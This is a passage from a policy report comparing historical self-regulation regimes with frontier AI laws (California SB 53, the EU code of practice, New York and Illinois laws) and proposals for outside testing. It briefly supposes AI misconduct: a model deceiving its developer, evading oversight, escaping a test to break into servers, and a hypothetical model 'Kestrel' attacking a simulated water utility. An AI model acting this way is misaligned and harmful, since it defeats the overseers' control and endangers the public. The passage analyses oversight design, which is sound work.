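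Under the second option, banks could comply without becoming much safer. Loans to financially sound companies and risky ones carried the same weight, so a bank could earn more by making the riskier loan without holding extra capital. Banks exploited such gaps for years. In 2004 the committee replaced the weights with a more detailed framework, but this did not prevent the 2008 banking crisis.

The committee had no power to punish anyone. National supervisors wrote the rule into their own regulations, as the American agencies did in 1989 according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, and checked their own banks. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, including many that had not helped to write it. A bank from a country with weaker rules would have found it harder to expand abroad or borrow from banks that followed the committee's rule.

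Some scholars doubt that the aim was fairness. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted to make their own banks safer without making them less competitive, and used the accord to shift the cost onto Japanese banks. The sequence of events fits this reading, since two governments settled the terms before inviting the others in. But Japan also won a provision that let banks count 45 percent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, which suited Japanese banks because they owned so many shares.

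If the accord was meant to weaken Japanese banks, investors weren't convinced that it would. John Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, examined share prices around the main announcements and found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained. He concluded that an equal ratio had not removed the banks' cost advantage. In the example above, if one country's shareholders will accept 10 percent instead of 15, a bank there can hold the full $8 million of capital and still fund its loans for $5.4 million a year instead of $5.8 million. The accord therefore levelled the playing field in the sense of equal rules but not equal chances. The advantage did not last. When Japanese share prices collapsed in the early 1990s, much of the capital that the concession had allowed was lost.

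### What the lasting rules had in common

| | Recombinant DNA | US nuclear power | Ozone layer | Bank capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the talks | Researchers in the field | Utilities, after an accident | UN agency and a few governments | US and British regulators |
| Who was largely absent | Infection experts, the public | The public | Developing countries | Countries outside the Group of Ten |
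| Main rule | Containment matched to risk; some experiments banned | Regular inspection and grading | Limits on CFCs, later a phase-out | Capital of 8% of risk-weighted assets |
| Treatment of outsiders | Voluntary compliance; a binding law in Cambridge | None, since every operator joined | Trade bans, then money for joining | Weaker access to major markets |
| Who checked | NIH and local committees | INPO and the NRC | Governments' own reports, plus air measurements | National supervisors |
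| Outcome | Rules relaxed as fears faded | INPO still operates, with some serious misses | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs | Wide adoption, much gaming, replacement in 2004 |

In every case in the table, somebody could withhold something the regulated party needed. NIH could deny grants, the NRC permission to operate, the ozone treaty's members access to their markets, and bank supervisors entry to the main financial centres. Fines played a small part. The 1974 moratorium was an exception because it worked without anyone having such power, but it had to hold for only seven months before Asilomar, and the agreements that followed it were weakening within about a year. The White House accord of September 2026 is more like those agreements than the rules that replaced them.

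The regulated parties also tended to accept a common rule when they feared a worse alternative. American scientists preferred NIH guidelines to a different law in every town, utilities feared what another accident would do to the whole industry, and DuPont faced tighter American limits that would not bind its foreign competitors. A company's support for a rule may therefore be self-serving and still be useful, because the threat that prompted it often keeps the company negotiating.

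The ozone treaty and, eventually, the DNA guidelines had regular procedures for considering new evidence. Before 1979, NIH had no such procedure, so officials spent more than two years removing restrictions they knew were unnecessary. AI rules would need to be tightened or loosened at least as quickly as the ozone and later DNA procedures allowed, because AI capabilities change within months.

Several of these rules applied to things an inspector can count, such as tonnes of CFCs, litres of bacterial culture and dollars of capital, and this may be harder to copy for AI. Training compute can also be counted, but like bank capital, it can miss the danger. INPO managed without a simple number by sending experienced people to look at how a plant was run, which is closer to what embedded evaluators would do. At Peach Bottom, they diagnosed the problems accurately, but very little changed until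 the regulator stepped in.

### The limits of four cases

These cases are famous partly because their rules lasted, so they need to be compared with attempts that failed, including some that looked promising. American chemical manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after the disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Like INPO, it followed an accident that had damaged a whole industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. The lack of sanctions is a plausible explanation, and it fits what happened at Peach Bottom. But the chemical industry also had many more companies, more varied products and more direct competition than the nuclear utilities, and any of these could explain part of the difference between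 the two programmes' results.

The same difficulty arises within each case. CFCs were covered by a well-designed treaty, but they also had only a few large producers and workable substitutes, and scientists had observed a hole in the ozone layer. The four cases differ in at least a dozen such ways, so even careful reading cannot separate the causes.

How long a rule lasts is also a poor measure of whether it works. The DNA guidelines lasted, but the danger they addressed was mostly imaginary. The Basel ratio spread around the world while banks found ways to take more risk under it. CFCs are the only case with a long physical record of the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

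The cases can disprove sweeping claims. Competitors have accepted binding limits on a profitable product before governments had proof of the full damage, and a treaty has reached nearly every producer without a world government to enforce it. The cases also show that an industry's own inspectors can be useful but are not enough.

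## How were the existing frontier AI rules negotiated, and whom do they bind?

California and the European Union both considered requiring outside inspection of frontier developers, and companies resisted in both places. California's legislature dropped the idea, while the EU kept it, with exceptions, in a code of practice that companies may decline to sign.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. Its sponsors, the outside groups that helped write and promote it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a staff paper on the bill that followed, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, a way to shut their models down, risk assessments and third-party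 audits. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine sets of rules and commitments, reports experts' view that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

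OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic offered its support if the legislature made changes. It objected to fines before any harm had occurred and to a new agency with the power to set safety rules. Wiener conceded most of these points in August, leaving a board with a smaller role in place of the agency. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

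*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the trade association CCIA, attributes Newsom's veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, as quoted by CSIS, Newsom complained partly that the bill was too narrow, since smaller, more specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. But he also objected to strict standards for even the basic uses of a large model, which is consistent with CCIA's account. He wanted any law to rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

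### The working group and SB 53

To get that evidence, Newsom turned to academics. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on 17 June. The reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047.

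The report set out principles under the motto "trust but verify" but endorsed no bill. Companies would disclose how they manage risk, and others could check those disclosures. The report also favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) highlights the report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient.

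Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which the state senate passed by 37 votes to 0 in May. That vote is weak evidence of support for safety rules, because he added the main duties on developers only in July (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Assembly passed the fuller bill by 45 votes to 7 in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
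|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Required | Kept; the developer must publish it and follow it |
| Power to shut a model down | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Included | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Required | Added in July 2025, then removed |
| Checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
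| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Kept, if the state funds it |
| Revenue threshold | None | Added: $500 million a year for most duties |
| Reports on risks from internal use | None | Added: confidential summaries to the state |

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project. They relied heavily on the academics' work to argue for the bill. In a letter reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project and its allies matched the bill's duties, including those on internal use and cybersecurity, to passages in the working group's report. They also said that the bill's requirements were modest compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

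The listed opponents were eight business associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. No frontier developer is listed as a supporter or opponent, although Anthropic had endorsed the bill a day before staff checked the list. CSIS links the loss of the audit requirement to industry opposition. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of its own rules. The final text is narrower and allows a state office to accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's.

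Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 out of concern about dangerous models from smaller developers, yet the law he then signed has a revenue threshold that spares those developers most of its duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general propose including such companies. Under the final text, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

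Some of the people who shaped the policy have since changed employers. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study that Scott Singer led, Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, an adviser to the study is at OpenAI, and one of its writers is at the state office that receives incident reports. These moves show that regulators and companies are hiring from the same small pool of experts, but they are not evidence that anyone slanted their advice.

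### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Legislators left the details of how to meet these duties to a code of practice, which was to be drawn up under the European Commission's AI Office by 2 May 2025.

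The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write the text. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards (chaired by Bengio) and internal governance. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

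Rights groups protested when the third draft of the code moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to a list of risks it might consider. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The American state laws all omit large-scale manipulation.

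Outside evaluation caused another dispute. Industry argued that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, which allows a company to evaluate its own models. Bengio held that companies should not "grade their own homework", in a phrase CSIS quotes. The final code requires external evaluators unless a developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could become important if few evaluators have the skills, since the developer is responsible for the search.

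In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had privileged access. The developers had attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most civil society groups had to make their case in large online meetings and written comments. The Commission said that the code was addressed mainly to developers, and that all participants could read summaries of the workshops.

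The explanation is partly reasonable, because rules that nobody can carry out are of little use, and developers know what they can carry out. But critics who only read a summary afterwards can't answer a company's claim while the chairs are listening. The AI Office could easily have invited a few critics with technical knowledge to each workshop. The results suggest that access helped the companies but didn't give them control. They got a narrower list of compulsory risks and the exceptions on outside evaluation, but they failed to remove the outside evaluation requirement. They did get it removed in California, where academics advised but legislators did the drafting.

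The resemblance between the two sets of rules does not independently confirm that they are right. CSIS points out that the same people took part in both. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a European working group, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report while serving as a vice-chair in Brussels. Largely the same companies and many of the same civil society groups also took part, and some of those groups shared funders. People from the Global South had little part in either.

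### Signing, signing in part and refusing

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

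A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the law. Meta and xAI have the same four duties as OpenAI if their models are capable enough. A signatory can cite the code as a recognised way of meeting these duties, while a non-signatory must show the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has said it may send non-signatories more requests for information and access to their models. It can also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine.

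A company that refuses to sign the code has more freedom to choose how it complies with the law. It can avoid the code's requirement for external evaluators unless the AI Office decides that its internal testing is inadequate. The public loses little if Meta's own evaluators are good. If they aren't, Meta has saved time that its rivals spent, and the playing field stays uneven until officials notice the weak testing.

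### Comparing the laws

New York and Illinois have followed California. New York's RAISE Act was initially stricter than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releases that posed certain risks, and an early draft also required third-party evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act closely resembles SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 and kept the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

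| Law | Who is covered | Thresholds | Main duties | Outside audit | Incident reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | More than 10^26 operations; large means over $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; summarise internal-use risks for the state | None; must disclose whether outsiders took part | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
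| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Same | Similar to California's, without whistleblower protection | None; same disclosure | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Mainly large frontier developers | Same | Similar to California's | Every year, by an independent auditor | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Civil penalties |
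| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with most duties on those posing systemic risk | 10^23 operations for basic duties, 10^25 for the rest; no revenue threshold | Evaluate models, reduce risks, keep them secure | Not in the Act; in the code, with exceptions | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

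The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also finds in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that the three state laws are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory disclosure is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, adds Connecticut to the list, though its law covers only whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk.

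The three state laws share definitions, which prevents most duplicate paperwork. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that together the laws form a coherent system comparable to the EU's, and that developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. The second claim is plausible for the Illinois audit, because a developer normally has one safety framework for the whole company, so an auditor who checks it for Illinois is in effect checking the framework used everywhere else.

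OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in June 2026 it proposed writing the three state laws into federal law and then preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). A company that already complies with those laws would face little extra cost if they became national, and would be protected from stricter state laws.

### Who falls outside

Every law in the table has to define which models count as frontier models. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a broad definition burdens harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The American laws set their computation thresholds ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's fuller duties but outside all three state laws. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the EU can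 also designate a model trained with less computation because of its capabilities. No American state can do that without changing its law.

Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counts three models above the American compute threshold and about 15 more between the European and American thresholds. The three came from xAI and OpenAI, which would mean that SB 53 doesn't cover Anthropic or Google, but this is doubtful. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it thought the law applied to it. The statute also counts computation from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which outsiders find hard to estimate. This uncertainty is a weakness because rivals and campaign groups can't easily tell whom the law binds.

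The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap. A start-up with $5 billion from investors, no sales and a model trained with 10^27 operations would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. It would have to report critical incidents, and it could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. When it released a model, it would have to publish a few basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not need a safety framework or a published risk assessment. Even the duties it did have would have little force, since the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

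An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act was meant to cover cheap but powerful models. It applied to distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, probably because of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose low-cost R1 model had drawn wide attention in January 2025. The legislature removed this provision, and CSIS suspects it did so partly because developers could reach the same result with another technique. That is a fair objection to naming a technique in law, but a weaker one to covering capable models however developers made them, which is roughly what the EU's power of designation does.

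### How level is the field among those inside?

Large developers in California formally have identical duties under SB 53. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* suggests that the law's bigger effect may be cultural, but also says it levels the playing field, because much of it requires practices that the major companies already claimed to follow. A developer can no longer save money by having no framework at all.

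However, each developer writes its own framework, and the state punishes it for breaking that framework. If one company promises an outside test before every release, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both release a model without an outside test, only the first has clearly broken the law. SB 53 therefore exposes the more careful company to greater legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to be vague. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause pledge.

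The Illinois audit will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but a company that follows a weak framework will still pass. The EU handles this better because the Act itself sets developers' duties, so the AI Office can tell a developer that its methods are inadequate even if the developer followed them fully.

### Internal use before release

Several of the incidents that alarmed officials in 2026 occurred while developers were testing models, so it matters whether the laws apply before release. SB 53 applies before release to some extent. A large developer's framework must cover risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These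 summaries are exempt from the state's open-records law, so the public does not see them.

SB 53's incident reporting requirement is weaker than it first appears. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone, its developer might well have nothing to report. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The remaining possibility, harm from a catastrophic risk, involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Yet such a break-in is the sort of early warning that the working group wanted the state to collect.

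The EU's code is stricter about incidents, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is injured. But Huijts argues that the AI Act may not cover incidents in controlled testing environments, because it generally applies to models on the market. Some obligations do apply before release if a model is intended for the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that such a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which can happen during training, and the code asks signatories to assess risks throughout development. A model that a company builds purely for its own research could still fall outside all of these rules.

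### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. It is mostly too early to expect one, because the EU's powers over general-purpose models are four months old, New York's act is not yet in force, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

California has had longer, and it has had at least one public complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was about how to read a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so the Midas Project could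 do little more than complain.

California's fines are also small for a large developer. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The chance of being caught matters too, as in the two-company game. If California catches one violation in ten, a $1 million fine makes a violation unprofitable only if the company gains less than $100,000 from it. The EU could fine the same company $600 million, which at the same odds would outweigh a gain of up to $60 million. Bad publicity adds to both deterrents and may be the larger part of California's.

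SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that deals specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Local governments therefore can't make up for a weak state law the way Cambridge made up for weak federal DNA guidelines in 1977.

Newsom now wants stricter rules. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. His outside expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies. Newsom has already signed two bills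 that prepare for outside checks, SB 813 on verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors.

SB 1047 included both independent testing and shutdown provisions. In an analysis covering developments through June, CSIS concluded that shutdown requirements had lost support, and none of the newer state bills it examined contained one. The summer's incidents seem to have changed the governor's mind about what the evidence justifies. His proposals need legislation, which the business associations that opposed SB 53 can oppose too.

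## What form could public oversight take?

Newsom wants California to require independent tests of frontier models and to have the power to shut those models down. Several AI companies have also published designs for outside oversight, mostly for the United States as a whole. Nearly all of the designs would have outsiders examine a model before its release, but they differ on who the outsiders would be and whether anyone could overrule the company.

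A hypothetical case makes the forms of oversight easier to compare. A company finishes training a model, Kestrel, on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 April. On 20 March, outside testers discover that Kestrel will break into a simulated water utility if a user words the request in a certain way. The company believes its filters will catch almost all such requests, but the testers disagree.

| Design | Who tests Kestrel | Who pays | Who can stop the release | How the company can appeal | If a company stays out |
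|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | The agency, or private testers it licenses | Unsettled | The government | Through an administrative process | It breaks the law |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first, later the body | Unsettled | It loses prestige at first, later the US market |
| Federal review without a veto | A federal testing office | Taxpayers | Nobody | There is no refusal to appeal | It breaks the law |
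| Licensed private verifiers | A verifier of the company's choice | The company | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | It breaks the law, if verification is compulsory |

### A federal agency on the aviation model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed oversight based on that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it. Any AI model above a compute threshold would have to undergo outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with protection against political favouritism.

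According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which California's revenue threshold largely exempts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a post with the same title as the essay, describes the outside evaluator's job as publishing a review of the developer's own evaluations and risk reports. Such a review is less demanding than testing Kestrel afresh, and a reviewer who only read the company's results might have missed the attack on the water utility.

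Amodei asked for more in November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that under his proposal, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. The agency could then step in on Kestrel from 1 March, when the company's own engineers might start using the model, instead of waiting until 1 April. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that the testers would try to steal the model's weights and the company's algorithmic secrets, and that any block would follow a defined administrative process.

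Anthropic's draft bill in June left the decision to a judge, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also sends the government to court. Kestrel may be on sale while officials try to persuade a judge, so an order issued directly by an agency is better protection against an immediate danger. But the company would then lose sales while it appeals, even if the agency turns out to be wrong, and court approval is better protection against an official with a grudge. A law could combine the two by letting an agency's order take effect at once but expire unless a judge confirms it within, say, ten days.

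The FAA is less independent than the comparison suggests. It has long delegated much of its certification work to the manufacturers' employees, partly because the manufacturers had more engineers who understood the aircraft. Investigators criticised this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would be tempted to delegate for the same reason.

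Amodei wants existing liability to continue alongside the new rules, so passing the tests would not protect a company from lawsuits. A utility that Kestrel damaged, for example, could still sue. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that liability should continue but doubts that the tests would constrain companies. He notes that the major companies already test their models before release, and he wants Anthropic to explain what would force a company to act on a bad result.

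### An industry-funded standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, took its model from finance instead of aviation. That model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund this self-regulatory organisation, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

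The AI body would have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, so highly capable models developed with little computation would still be covered. This would apply to models from any country, whether or not their weights were open. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

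Kestrel's developer would submit it up to 30 days before release, so no earlier than 2 March. Submission would be voluntary at first, and the company could ignore the 20 March finding and release Kestrel on schedule. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the assessment was ready, or how a company could contest a failing grade. Appeals might work as they do under FINRA's rules, which let a broker appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

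The voluntary stage lacks FINRA's main source of power, the threat of expulsion. An American brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to be a FINRA member, so expulsion puts it out of business. Hassabis offers prestige instead, but a rival that skipped the review could gain up to 30 days on Kestrel. The voluntary stage is most useful as a short trial of the tests, with an end date set in law.

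The proposal also mainly concerns release, so a company that failed the assessment could keep Kestrel off the market and still use it internally. Hassabis does allow for stronger measures, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted his suggestion that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. That slowdown would carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreement among rivals unless a federal order backed it.

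### A federal review without a veto

In the same week as Trump's June executive order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Under the blueprint, Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it, and give it time to build up its staff. The most capable models would then need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

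CAISI would tell Kestrel's developer what it had found and recommend a fix. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, but it could still release Kestrel on 1 April. OpenAI's reasons are that the office is new and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. Publicity might well be enough for Kestrel, because few customers would want to defend buying a model that attacks water utilities. Publicity would do less about a danger that doesn't affect customers. The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November seem to require somebody with the power to refuse a release.

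The blueprint also sets a deadline, and if CAISI fails to finish its evaluation in time, for lack of staff or computers for example, the developer may release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of the blueprint, concludes that the requirement is therefore only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows. If CAISI could complete two evaluations a month and four companies submitted models in March, two of the models could be released without a finished evaluation. A deadline is still reasonable, since an agency could otherwise block a model by doing nothing. Congress could reduce the problem by allowing one extension, or by having the company pay for extra testers.

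Under OpenAI's plan, organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess the largest developers' security, their internal use of powerful models, and their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Federal agencies could not use frontier models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, so a developer that refused evaluation would lose some government business.

Sam Altman's international proposal is much less developed. In June he told G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). A fortnight later he called for a US-led international forum of government representatives, technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman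 calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) lists aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as his precedents, and calls enforcement the open question.

Losing that access would worry a country that relies on American models, but not a company that can train Kestrel itself. The forum would matter for Kestrel only if a national government adopted the forum's standard. OpenAI seems to accept this, since Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, treats federal legislation as the foundation for the international effort. OpenAI had earlier said it would support a body that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

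### Licensed private verifiers

The idea of licensed verifiers predates the other proposals. Gillian Hadfield, who advised Newsom this autumn, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets a required outcome, such as a limit on how often models help attackers. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it, and every developer has to hire one. The regulators compete on price and method, while the government inspects them and can revoke their licences. A private regulator can pay engineers more than a government office can and change its tests without waiting for new legislation.

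Verifiers might compete by being lenient. If one refused to approve Kestrel, the company could look for another. The government would have to notice which verifiers were too lenient, and that requires some testing skill of its own. Requiring every new verifier to see its predecessor's findings would also help.

Amodei's June essay mentions regulatory markets as an alternative to tests by an agency, so the two designs overlap. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* instead combines them in sequence, with the government doing the checking at first and gradually handing it over if a healthy private market develops. The government must approve every private verifier and always keep the authority to act when one fails. This sequence is sensible because officials who have tested models themselves will be better at judging the verifiers they license.

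Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would assess whether a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk reduction are adequate. This goes further than checking that a company follows its own framework, which may be weak. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk" (bill text quoted by Crowell & Moring). But the bill sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. Kestrel's attack on a single utility might not meet it, and the secretary would then have no emergency power to stop the attack.

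California has begun to prepare for private verification through SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certificate very valuable. Amodei's position on liability rules out offering legal protection in exchange for certification. AB 1405, which concerns a state register of auditors, addresses the more basic problem that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. Without a register, a city or hospital that wants to hire one has little information to judge candidates by.

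### Who pays the testers, and who picks them?

Most of these designs would use at least some industry money. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy compare this to credit ratings. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them and could take their business elsewhere. The agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

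The pressure could be worse in AI because there are so few clients. A testing firm with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left in anger. A compulsory levy on all developers would weaken this threat, especially if a public body then assigned the testers. Good evidence for this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common pool, and re-checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely to report false compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

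A standards body also needs a board that stays independent. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but the council proposal describes a risk of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities. Counting the members on each side won't detect this, but public disclosure of members' financial interests, fixed terms and a ban on moving straight to a regulated company might slow it down.

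Hot Air makes the broader accusation that the outside auditors in Amodei's plan would be people and groups connected to Anthropic through funding, friendship or marriage. It goes too far in dismissing the whole plan for this reason, since a government agency could do the testing under Amodei's proposal. But the AI safety field is small, and an evaluator can depend on a company's founders or investors even if the company itself never pays it, so licensing rules should cover those ties too.

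### Access, secrets and skill

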